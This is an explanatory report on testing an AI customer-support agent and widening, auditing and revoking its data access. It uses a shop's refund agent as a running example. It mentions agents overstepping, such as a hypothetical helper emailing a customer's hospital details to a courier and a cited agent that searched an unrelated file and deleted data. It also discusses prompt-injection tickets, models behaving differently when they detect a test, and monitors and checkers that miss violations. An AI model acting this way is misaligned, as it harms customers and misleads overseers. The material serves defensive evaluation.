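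In a second test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened it. Apollo withheld another set of attacks for the retest. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic never saw these attacks, so it can't have fixed them one by one. The shop's security staff could likewise withhold a third of their malicious tickets from the developers.

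Shadow running is the first test on real customers, with their misspellings, half-remembered dates and three questions in one message. The support workers decide without seeing the agent's draft, so it can't influence them. When a worker and the agent disagree, someone else has to judge who was right, because workers make mistakes too. The log also gives the shop its first evidence of which records the agent opens when handling claims that weren't prepared as tests.

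However, shadow running doesn't test how the agent handles replies to its own messages. If the agent's draft asks Priya for a photo of the crack, she never sees the question, so the shop doesn't learn what the agent would have done with her answer. Shadow running also can't test the agent against an attacker who adjusts his next message to the agent's last reply.

Supervised live work covers the whole conversation, and most companies depend on something like it. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents rely mainly on people to evaluate them, and that 75% of the teams use no formal benchmarks. The teams they interviewed usually start with their own employees as users, because errors do less harm there and someone is nearby to notice them. However, this tests the agent less thoroughly, since employees have little reason to send it malicious requests.

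An independent auditor can find what the team has overlooked or has a reason not to look for. A useful auditor tries the credentials herself, requests records that the agent shouldn't get, and compares the agent's log with the database's own. If she only reads the team's policy and test report, she learns only whether the team documented its work. Even a thorough audit describes the system as it was on the day she tested it, and changing the model or adding a tool can make the audit out of date. Who decides what to publish also matters. Apollo and Trajectory Labs ran their own tests, but Anthropic reported the results in an article promoting auto mode.

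### When supervisors stop reading

The value of evidence from supervised work depends on how well the supervisors catch dangerous requests. In the same article, Anthropic describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

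These testers were working on other people's code and had nothing at stake, so they were probably less careful than a support worker who has to answer to a customer. Anthropic also had an interest in making manual approval look poor. These factors less easily explain the decline during a session, because testers early and late in a session differed only in how many requests they had already seen.

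The most natural measure of an agent's record, how often people approve what it proposes, is therefore unreliable. The Cloud Security Alliance wants people to accept over 95% of an agent's recommendations before it may act without approval. It cites a healthcare IT team whose agent passed that mark, with people approving the recommendations unchanged. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are surely harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does show that an agent can pass 95% whether its supervisors agree with it or have stopped reading.

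The shop can test whether workers are checking the agent's drafts carefully by planting errors. Suppose it slips 40 wrong drafts into a month's work, such as a refund on the wrong order or a reply containing another customer's postcode, and removes them before they reach any customers. If the workers catch 36, their approval of the other drafts is useful evidence that the agent is doing well. If they catch six, their approval is very weak evidence, and the agent should go back to shadow running until the shop has changed how people review its work. The IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Both take less work than planting errors, but a low rate of overruling, like a high rate of approval, could mean either that the agent is doing well or that the workers aren't checking carefully.

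It also helps to ask people fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans it presents. Part of that difference must come from taste, since a plan gives people more to dislike than a single command does. Still, a worker who reads one page with the complaint, the evidence and the proposed refund is more likely to notice a mistake than one who clicks "yes" to six lookups, which the broker can check instead.

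### From tidy copies to real customers

An agent that does well at stage 2 may do badly at stage 3, even with the same model and instructions.

Real records are messier than test data. Ahmed lists several ways in which agents fail on company databases. They may ask for columns that don't exist, join tables on the wrong field, or use the wrong kind of identifier. Suppose the shop's orders table uses customer numbers, while its payments system uses billing numbers from an older supplier. Developers who invent test data will probably give each customer one number everywhere, so the agent never has to tell the two kinds apart. On live records, it may search for a billing number among the customer numbers, find nothing, and wrongly tell Priya that she has never bought a kettle. The query would run without an error.

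Synthetic generators also tend to lose rare cases, and masking can remove the detail that made a case unusual. Developers who write claims by hand include the problems they can think of, which the agent's instructions already cover. The shop can get better examples by asking each support worker for the five strangest claims they remember. These will include cases developers would be unlikely to invent, such as a customer who returned the wrong kettle to the wrong shop and wants both kettles refunded. Support workers won't remember every unusual case, so some will appear only in live records.

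Test data also contains no messages from real attackers. The security staff can write malicious tickets, but they know what the agent is supposed to do and usually have only a few days. A real attacker who wants free kettles can send a message every evening for a year and learn from each reply.

The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. A model learns about the system it is connected to only from its instructions and the text in its context window, but these can reveal that the system isn't live. The shop's test database might be called "refunds_staging", with a customer named "Test User" and prices that all end in .00. A model that notices such signs may be more careful than usual, and then its good conduct won't carry over to live work. It could also be less careful because it assumes that no real customer can be harmed.

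The six cyber-security agencies warn that models may act differently during evaluation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and concluded that many of the riskiest, including apparent thefts of data, probably came from evaluations, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. If researchers can guess from the content of a request that it is a test, a model may be able to do so too.

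The shop can measure the effect by running the same claims twice, once with the telltale signs of a test and once with realistic names, prices and database labels. If the agent opens more records in the realistic version, its earlier results made it look safer than it is. No difference is mildly reassuring, although the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the test was about the dangerous command. A shop testing whether its agent opens other customers' orders could take the same precaution by giving it an ordinary refund claim and leaving privacy out of the instructions. The agent might still detect that it is in a test, but it would have less information about which behaviour to improve.

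Shadow running removes most of these problems, because the records and messages are real. The agent may still notice that its drafts never get an answer. To make this less obvious, the shop can give it each real message in turn, including the customer's replies to the support worker, and ask what it would do next.

### Trust that grows with use

Anthropic's study of autonomy is the best evidence of how people give an agent more freedom when they don't have to follow set stages. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for the length of uninterrupted work also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though a typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds.

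Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is a fair point, given how badly Anthropic's testers did at approving actions.

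Anthropic has some evidence that giving agents more freedom is worthwhile. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

But a user's familiarity with an agent is poor evidence that giving it wider data access is safe. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting because the requests annoyed them, not because they trusted the agent more. Users who had a bad experience probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the figures for experienced users mostly cover satisfied ones. Programming also differs from work with customer data. As Anthropic points out, programmers can run code to see whether it works, while in other fields checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing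 it. Even in programming, running the code would not reveal that the agent had read a file it didn't need.

Interrupting an agent doesn't do much to control what it reads either. Anthropic had Claude identify why users had interrupted it in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17%. None of the five most common reasons was that Claude had opened something private. By the time a user notices such a lookup, the text is already in the agent's context window.

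Familiarity can even make things worse. Fintech News Singapore, reporting on the IMDA's framework, describes automation bias as the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past. After six good months with the refund agent, a support worker has seen hundreds of correct refunds, but she wouldn't have seen any needless lookups because lookups don't appear on her screen. She knows from experience that the agent is useful, but not whether it stays within its grant.

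An agent's requests for access are a better guide to what to add to its grant than a year without complaints, which doesn't show which data it lacks. In the study, when Claude Code stopped by itself, 12% of the time it was asking for missing credentials or access. The shop can log every such request, along with the agent's reason for making it, to learn which data the task needs. A hundred requests for earlier orders of the same item would be a good reason to consider adding those orders to the grant.

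### When a clean record says little

A weakness of all staged schemes is that an agent earns more access by behaving well with less, though it may have had no chance to behave badly at the lower stage. For example, an agent that has only seen invented tickets has had no real customer addresses to leak, so its clean record doesn't show that it would protect them.

A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a particular flaw, which is that it will reveal confidential text when a ticket contains a hidden instruction. The agent then gets a clean record. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief, the chance of the flaw is now

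P(flaw | clean) = P(flaw) × P(clean | flaw) ÷ P(clean).

If the tickets contained almost no hidden instructions, even a flawed agent would have had, say, a 99% chance of keeping a clean record. Assuming that a sound agent always keeps one, months of good conduct lower the chance that the agent has the flaw only from 20% to 19.8%. If the shop instead runs attack tests that a flawed agent would pass only 10% of the time, and the agent passes, the chance falls from 20% to about 2.4%.

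More time at a stage helps only if it gives the agent new opportunities to fail, which is a reason to distrust any rule that promotes an agent after a fixed number of weeks. This doesn't settle how many tests a company needs, but tests that give the agent no new opportunities to fail won't be enough, however many the company runs.

One way to keep the record from one stage relevant to the next is to keep the steps small. Each step on the ladder is meant to change one main thing. Between stages 4 and 5 only the human check changes, and between stages 5 and 6 the agent gains one new operation. If errors increase after a step, the shop then has a good idea why. But a series of small steps can add up to access that nobody would have approved all at once, so the data owner should compare each proposed stage with the original grant as well as with the previous stage.

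Another reply is that the shop can take the access back. AWS recommends systems that automatically reduce an agent's freedom when they detect a security problem, and the Cloud Security Alliance demotes a top-level agent after any significant incident. Taking access back works well for write access if the agent's changes can be undone. For example, the 24-hour delay at stage 6 gives a worker time to cancel a wrong refund before any money moves.

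Revoking access works much less well for reading. The shop can revoke a credential in seconds, but it can't take back data the agent has already sent to the provider or a stranger. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its study as irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. A company whose agent handles customer data should also count a lookup as irreversible if it sends a real ticket to an outside model.

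The best reply is to test directly for the harm that each step makes possible, before taking the step:

| Step | New harm | Test aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| To shadow running | Real customers' data reaches the agent, its logs and the provider | Ask the broker for other customers' records; send invented details and check who stores them |
| To supervised reading | A reply carries private details to the wrong person | Plant invented secrets and hidden instructions in test tickets, and look for the secrets at every exit |
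| To unsupervised reading | Nobody sees a bad reply before the customer does | Plant bad replies among the finished ones and time how long the sampling and alerts take to find them |
| To narrow writing | Wrong or repeated refunds | Attack the refund tool with simulated payments, then practise cancelling |

Several of these tests check the limits around the agent rather than its character. Zhou and Zhang recommend such tests, saying an evaluation should cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour. If the database blocks access to a neighbour's order however the agent asks, the shop doesn't have to trust the agent not to retrieve it. This mostly answers the objection for blocked actions, but the objection still applies to whatever the agent is allowed to do. A row limit can't detect whether a reply to Priya quotes more of her medical history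 than it needs to, so the shop depends on tests and on people who read the replies.

Tests aimed at a known harm also miss harms nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for starting each stage with a small share of the claims, even after the agent has passed every test.

Some access should stay closed however good the agent's record is. AWS expects certain limits to stay in place for the foreseeable future because the consequences of some actions are unacceptable, even if the agent has earned trust. For the shop, these limits would rule out writing to the backups and exporting the whole customer table. The agent needs neither to issue refunds, so a perfect record on refunds would not justify allowing them.

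## How many clean runs justify wider access

Before the shop widens its refund agent's access, it wants a record of runs in which the agent could have accessed out-of-scope data but didn't. A run is one complete task, from the customer's first message to the closed ticket, and a violation is a run with any out-of-scope access. A clean record of realistic length can be enough to justify letting the agent read one customer's records, but not enough to justify giving it the whole customer table.

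### The rule of three

Suppose every run has the same probability p of a violation, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular disaster in the operating theatre.

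| Violation rate to rule out | Runs needed with no violation | Runs needed with one violation | Time in shadow running, with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 20 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 200 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 5½ years |

The last column assumes that the agent shadows one in 20 of the shop's 300 daily refund claims, or 15 a day.

An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. If the shop's agent does so, its true rate may be far lower than 0.1%, or even zero. A supplier that claims to have "proved" a rate below 0.1% needs 2,995 clean runs for 95% confidence but only 693 for 50%.

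### What one violation costs

Suppose the shop wants the agent to handle all its support work, 2,000 tasks a day, instead of only the refund claims. A proven limit of 0.1% on the violation rate would still allow an average of two violations a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does.

Suppose the agent saves support workers 90 seconds per task on 2,000 tasks a day. At £20 an hour, that is 50p per task, or £1,000 a day. Suppose also that the database restricts the agent to the current customer's records, and that a typical violation, such as quoting the customer's medical history to a courier, does £50 of harm. Two violations a day would cost £100, a tenth of the benefit. If the agent can open the whole table, one violation could expose 200,000 customers and, at £50 each, do £10 million of harm.

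Harm cancels out the benefit when p equals the benefit per task divided by the harm per violation. Combining this with the rule of three gives the number of clean runs needed to show that the agent at least breaks even:

n ≈ 3 × harm per violation ÷ benefit per task

| What one violation exposes | Harm | Break-even violation rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's records | £50 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
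| 100 customers' records | £5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| All 200,000 customers' records | £10 million | 1 in 20 million | about 60 million |

The shop should aim for a failure rate well below break-even, because it gets the savings while its customers suffer much of the harm. For one customer's records, 2,995 clean runs give a tenfold margin below break-even.

Most violations by an agent with access to the whole table wouldn't expose all of it. But even if only one in 1,000 exposed the whole table, a violation rate of 0.1% would cost an average of £20,000 a day, 20 times the benefit. The shop would also need evidence that the share was that low, which it could get only by observing thousands of violations.

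### Rates too low to test

Engineers ran into the same difficulty with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still need 114 years.

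Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in a test. If a system needs one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. An agent partly fits this exception, since a company can run many copies of it at once. But the shop would run out of realistic tasks long before it ran out of computing time. It would need 82 years to collect sixty million tasks, and if it invented them instead, many would be near-copies.

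Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12½ years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only a few million miles without one. The shop can likewise measure how often its agent opens an unnecessary ticket, but not how often it would leak the whole customer table.

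When a second model checks the agent, their failure rates can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. In that case, an agent that oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and a checker that misses one violation in 1,000 would together let through one violation in a million tasks. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

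Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A ticket confusing enough to mislead the agent may well mislead the checker. A checker can still be worth having, but the company has to measure how often both fail on the same task, which again requires counting runs.

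### Credit for earlier evidence

The shop may feel that it already has some evidence, because the agent has done well on sanitised copies. Bayesian methods can account for this through a prior, which expresses in numbers what someone believed before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider someone with no prior knowledge. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

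t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. So after 3,000 clean runs, there is only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, and at 2,000 tasks a day, those next 3,000 runs take a day and a half.

The simplest way to include prior knowledge is to treat it as b clean runs that the shop has already seen. After n clean live runs, the 95% limit becomes 3/(b + n). Suppose the agent has had 10,000 clean runs on the sanitised copy, and the data owner decides that ten of those count as one live run. The shop then starts with the equivalent of 1,000 live runs and needs 1,995 more, instead of 2,995, to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

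The ten-to-one exchange rate is a guess, however. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and nobody has one for a test copy and live work either. They also show that a test adds little evidence when the reliability target is extreme. Someone who tests for a thousand hours can claim a typical failure-free time of a million hours only if they nearly believed that figure before testing. A reasonable prior can save the shop a thousand runs, but it can't save 60 million.

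Bayesian methods also correct a bias in the cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% upper limit out of caution can lead to poor decisions later. With a simple neutral prior, the chance of a violation on the next run after 2,995 clean ones is 1 in 2,997, about a third of the upper limit. The expected harm from reading single records is then about £33 a day, not £100. The shop can skip this calculation if access is worthwhile even at the upper limit, but should do it before refusing access.

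*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that upper limits are also misleading in comparisons. An agent with 300 clean runs looks ten times as dangerous as one with 3,000, although neither has failed.

### Runs that resemble one another

Suppose the shop runs each of 100 test claims 30 times and sees no violations. If the agent always behaves the same way on the same claim, these 3,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 100 runs, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

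Repeated-trial scores show how similar runs of the same task are. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts would succeed. τ-bench, the customer-service test, introduced pass^k in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 score was 25%.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested current models on Thinkingbox-Bench, their benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. They ran each task 20 times.

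| Model | Single attempts that succeed (pass@1) | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

These scores are too low for a company to leave such work to an unsupervised agent. They also show that the runs are far from independent. If each of Opus 5's attempts had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of the tasks. It did so on nearly half, so it must handle some tasks reliably and fail at others repeatedly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, found the same pattern in failures. In one group of its tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts.

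A failed task isn't necessarily an access violation. Most failures on Thinkingbox-Bench happened because the agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup. A wrong change to a record was the main problem in only 2% of Opus 5's failures, or about 0.7% of all its attempts. That is still seven times the 0.1% limit, even with cooperative simulated users rather than attackers. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent reads data it doesn't need, so the shop would need its own version of pass^k that counts the claims on which the agent stays within scope every time.

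Testing 3,000 different claims tightens the bound much more than testing 100 claims 30 times each. The shop also has to count each claim as one run, because the ten steps within a claim aren't independent.

A test that covers many different claims can still include too few of a rare type. If 1% of claims involve two accounts in one household, 2,995 runs include only about 30 of them, and even if all 30 are clean, the upper limit on their violation rate is 9.5%. If such claims rise to a tenth of the work at Christmas, they alone could push the overall violation rate to nearly 1%. The shop should therefore calculate a separate limit for each unusual type of claim that could do serious harm, and test more of those claims than a random sample would include.

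### Violations that nobody detects

A run looks clean if the agent did nothing wrong or if nobody noticed. If the shop's checks catch a share d of violations, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (d × n)

If the detector catches only half of violations, 2,995 apparently clean runs rule out a violation rate of 0.2% or higher, which is double the limit with a detector that catches them all. To rule out 0.1%, the shop needs 5,990 apparently clean runs. If the detector never catches a particular kind of violation, such as paraphrased medical details, no number of apparently clean runs can show how rare it is.

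The shop can estimate the catch rate d by planting violations in the logs, but it needs to plant many. If its checks find 20 out of 40, the true catch rate could be as low as about 36%, which would nearly triple the limit. The planted violations also have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

Reading thousands of logs by hand is expensive, so many companies will want a language model to do it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine an imperfect automatic judge with a smaller number of reliable human labels without losing the statistical guarantee. The method still needs those human labels, so a company that relies on the model alone doesn't get the guarantee.

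### Changes to the agent

A record of clean runs applies to only one version of the agent, including its model, instructions and tools. Even a fix creates a new version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long period without failures.

With 15 shadowed claims a day, the 0.1% test takes 200 days. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the shop will never finish the test. The shop can shadow more claims or ask the supplier to keep the old version available. It can also give the new version some credit for the old one's record, though how much is again a guess. The new version should probably get nearly full credit if only a greeting changed, and very little if the model is new.

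### Stopping when the numbers look good

Suppose a developer sees a violation on run 800, blames an odd test claim and restarts the count. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 clean runs. If the developer allows ten attempts, the chance that it passes at least one rises to 40%. Extending a test just once also raises the agent's chance of passing, from 5% to 7.6% if the developer plans 2,995 runs, sees one violation and decides to continue to 4,740.

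The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and permitted violations in advance. If a company wants the option of ending a test early because it is going well or badly, it can instead use an "anytime-valid" method, which lets it check the results after every run and stop whenever it likes.

Such methods work like a gambler betting against the claim that the violation rate is 0.1% or more. In a simple version, she starts with £1, each clean run multiplies her money by 1.0005, and each violation roughly halves it. If the claim is true, her money doesn't grow on average, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If she reaches £20, the shop can reject the claim, however often it has looked at the results. This takes 5,993 runs if all are clean, or about 7,380 with one violation. The flexible test therefore needs twice as many clean runs as the fixed one.

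Li, Hays and colleagues use a more refined bet to put an upper limit on the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure. A company that repairs each failure it finds may care mostly about failures it hasn't seen yet. On records of real coding agents at work, their method gave tighter limits than two simpler methods.

The result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If the shop puts every needless lookup in one category, it will soon stop finding new kinds, even though a lookup in the payments system could be much worse than those it has seen. A new failure could also do serious harm even if it is unlikely.

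### Attackers do not sample at random

The bound assumes that future messages resemble those in the test, but an attacker looks for one that doesn't. Ordinary customers may never write the one ticket in a million whose wording makes the agent overstep, but an attacker who discovers that wording can use it every time. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the company has approved the agent, so the company must keep monitoring the agent after approval.

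The shop still needs attack tests, but it shouldn't combine their results with those of ordinary runs into one violation rate. A thousand failed attacks don't show that the next one has at most a 0.3% chance of success, because attackers adapt.

### Which decisions counting can settle

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to prove an extremely low failure rate. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

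The shop could apply the same rule to its agent and assume at least one violation in 10,000 tasks, however good the record. At 2,000 tasks a day, that is at least one every five days. The shop can tolerate this if each violation exposes one customer's records, but not if a single violation can expose the whole table. It therefore needs a row limit in the database even if the agent has never opened a wrong record.

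| Access decision | Can counting settle it? | Hard limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the current customer's records | Yes, with about 3,000 varied runs and a tested detector | The database returns only her rows |
| Replying without a worker's check | Yes for ordinary mistakes, but not for attacks | Replies go only to her registered address |
| Paying refunds of up to £50 | Yes for occasional errors | One refund per order and a daily total |
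| Reading or exporting the whole customer table | No | No such access; a separate program answers questions about totals |
| Writing to the backups | No | Credentials that the agent can't reach |

The daily limit on refunds matters because failures can cluster. If a changed instruction made the agent approve every claim, 300 refunds of £50 would cost £15,000 in a day. A daily limit of £2,000 would cap the loss at that amount, whatever the cause.

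Hard limits can also reduce the number of clean runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes proving most of a program's possible inputs safe and testing only the rest. If the unproven part makes up a share w of all inputs and fails at a rate p_R, the overall failure rate is w × p_R. Suppose the database rule prevents the agent from opening another customer's record except in the 1% of tasks where several customers match the details given. If the shop tests only those tasks, it needs 2,995 clean runs to rule out an overall rate of 0.001% or higher for this kind of violation, compared with about 300,000 if it tests ordinary tasks.

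The calculation depends on the claim that the other 99% are safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a description of a system, and the real system may differ. For example, the warehouse copy may lack the row rule. The shop should therefore repeat its direct requests for forbidden records whenever a connection changes. Unlike a count of clean runs, one such request can reveal a missing rule immediately.

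## Reviewing, narrowing and withdrawing access

An agent's model, tools and data can change after it has earned wider access, so a company has to keep checking what the agent opens, remove access that it doesn't need, and be able to withdraw the rest quickly.

### What to record

For each access, the shop's broker (the program between the refund agent and the databases) could write an entry like this:

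| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
| User | Priya Shah, verified |
| Purpose | Refund claim for a kettle |
| Records | One order and two tickets, by number only |
| Decision | Allowed under version 3 of the grant |
| Approval | None needed for reading; for a refund, the worker's name and what she saw |
| Destination | The model's provider |

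The log should include refused requests, because they show what the agent tried to open. The agent must not be able to write or edit the log. The shop should also compare the log with the database's own, since any access that appears only in the database's log bypassed the broker.

Many companies would struggle to reconstruct what an agent did. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, more than two thirds couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Reaching Data No One Approved* reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance leaders, in which only 17% could produce a complete record of an agent's activity within an hour, and half couldn't within a working day. Kiteworks sells software that keeps such records.

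### Spotting out-of-scope access

The most direct check is to compare the records the agent opened with the records it needed to settle the claim. Each week, a support worker could take 50 closed claims and mark the records that each decision depended on. The agent will always have opened some others, because it can't tell that a ticket is irrelevant without reading it. But if it read 12 tickets to settle a claim about a kettle, and the customer had mentioned the kettle in only one of them, the shop should find out why.

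Alerts for unusual volume catch an agent that suddenly reads thousands of records, but they miss small, regular excesses. An agent that reads one unnecessary ticket for each of 300 claims a day will read 109,500 unnecessary tickets in a year without triggering an alert.

The shop can also plant honeytokens, which are records that no legitimate task would open, such as an invented customer and order. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that any access to a honeytoken is a warning because the record has no proper use. But the shop has to exempt jobs that read every row, such as the nightly backup.

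Decoys catch bulk reading much more reliably than single lookups. If the shop adds 200 invented customers to its 200,000 real ones, an agent that opens 1,000 records at random has a 63% chance of opening at least one decoy, while an agent that opens one wrong record has a 0.1% chance. With a row limit in place, the agent shouldn't be able to open any decoy, so a single hit means the limit has failed.

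Decoys can be credentials or tools as well as records. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post, proposes planting false credentials where a misbehaving agent would look. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds decoy tools to the agent's own list. A false token might have given PocketOS some warning, since its agent went looking in an unrelated file. But this would have worked only if the agent had tried the decoy first and the alert had cut it off automatically, because the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an email.

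*Optional Traps* (2026) connects a decoy's alert to a control that cuts off only the client that touched the decoy. It notes that few studies have compared systems with and without decoys, so the shop shouldn't assume that decoys will catch most misconduct. Decoys also have to look real, because according to *PHANTOM*, skilled attackers recognise ones made from a template, and an agent might too.

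### How quickly companies notice

Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. All worked at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Among the leaders, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on which data AI may access, but only about half of the organisations check access against the policy in real time.

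Written policies haven't prevented out-of-scope access, since 87% of leaders reported it in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* adds that about three quarters of that group, roughly 65% of all the leaders, had confirmed it. The rest of that group presumably only suspected it.

Fewer than one in five organisations caught the most recent case as it happened, and 55% take at least a day. The true share of cases caught live must be lower, because leaders could only report cases that somebody eventually noticed. Only 36% could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

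Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of leaders in Delinea's survey said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI's access when a session ended. Delinea profits from such findings, and its questions covered AI tools in general as well as agents. But Kiteworks reports a similar result from a survey by 1Password, another security company, in which 40% of developers give agents access that stays live after the task.

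### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Leftover access builds up when nobody is responsible for removing it. Sophos' *State of Identity Security 2026* found that only 34% of organisations regularly audit or rotate service accounts and other non-human identities. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these pilots left behind credentials that still worked.

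To find unused permissions, the shop should list what each credential allows, according to the system that enforces it, and cross off every permission the log shows the agent using in the past 90 days. The agent handles 27,000 claims in that time, so it would have used a permission needed once in 1,000 claims about 27 times. A permission it never used is probably unnecessary, unless it serves a seasonal task such as returns of Christmas presents. The data owner should check for such tasks before anyone removes the permission.

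The log can't show whether the agent needed the permissions it used. The agent may open a year of tickets on every claim just because it can. Zhou and Zhang describe SkillScope, a system that replays tasks to find actions that need more permission than the task does. The shop could replay 200 closed claims with only the last 90 days of tickets. If only two decisions change, the shop could shorten the agent's standing access to 90 days and let it request older tickets when a claim depends on them.

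Each correction needs an owner and a deadline. In Delinea's separate survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders, 95% were confident that their access controls would pass an external audit, but 26% had seen the same access problem in consecutive years, and 25% had problems that stayed open for at least three years.

### Revoking access in the middle of a claim

Suppose the refund agent has reached the stage where refunds of up to £50 go out after 24 hours. The shop has also given it a helper agent that asks the courier about deliveries. One morning, the refund agent gives the helper far too much:

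| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The refund agent reads Priya's order and two tickets |
| 10:02 | It passes both tickets to the helper, which needs only a delivery date |
| 10:03 | The helper emails the first ticket, which mentions Priya's hospital stay, to the courier |
| 10:05 | The refund agent queues a £42 refund |
| 10:06 | It files a compensation claim on the courier's website, and the connection drops before any reply arrives |
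| 10:07 | An alert reports a full ticket in an outgoing email |
| 10:10 | A support worker revokes the refund agent's grant |
| 10:11 | The refund agent requests an earlier order, and the broker refuses |
| 10:12 | The helper emails the second ticket to the courier |
| 10:14 | The worker revokes the helper's grant and ends both sessions |
| 10:20 | She puts the refund on hold |
| 10:25 | The courier confirms that it received the 10:06 claim |

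Revocation **before a read** works completely. It worked at 10:11 because the broker checks every request. If the broker had relied on a decision stored at 10:00, the agent would have got the order. Short-lived credentials are a useful backup in case nobody revokes access.

After the agent reads the tickets, they stay in its context window, and it could still quote them in a reply. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke a credential at once but need more time to end the session. The worker should therefore block the agent's outgoing channels when she revokes the grant. She should also delete anything the agent saved to memory.

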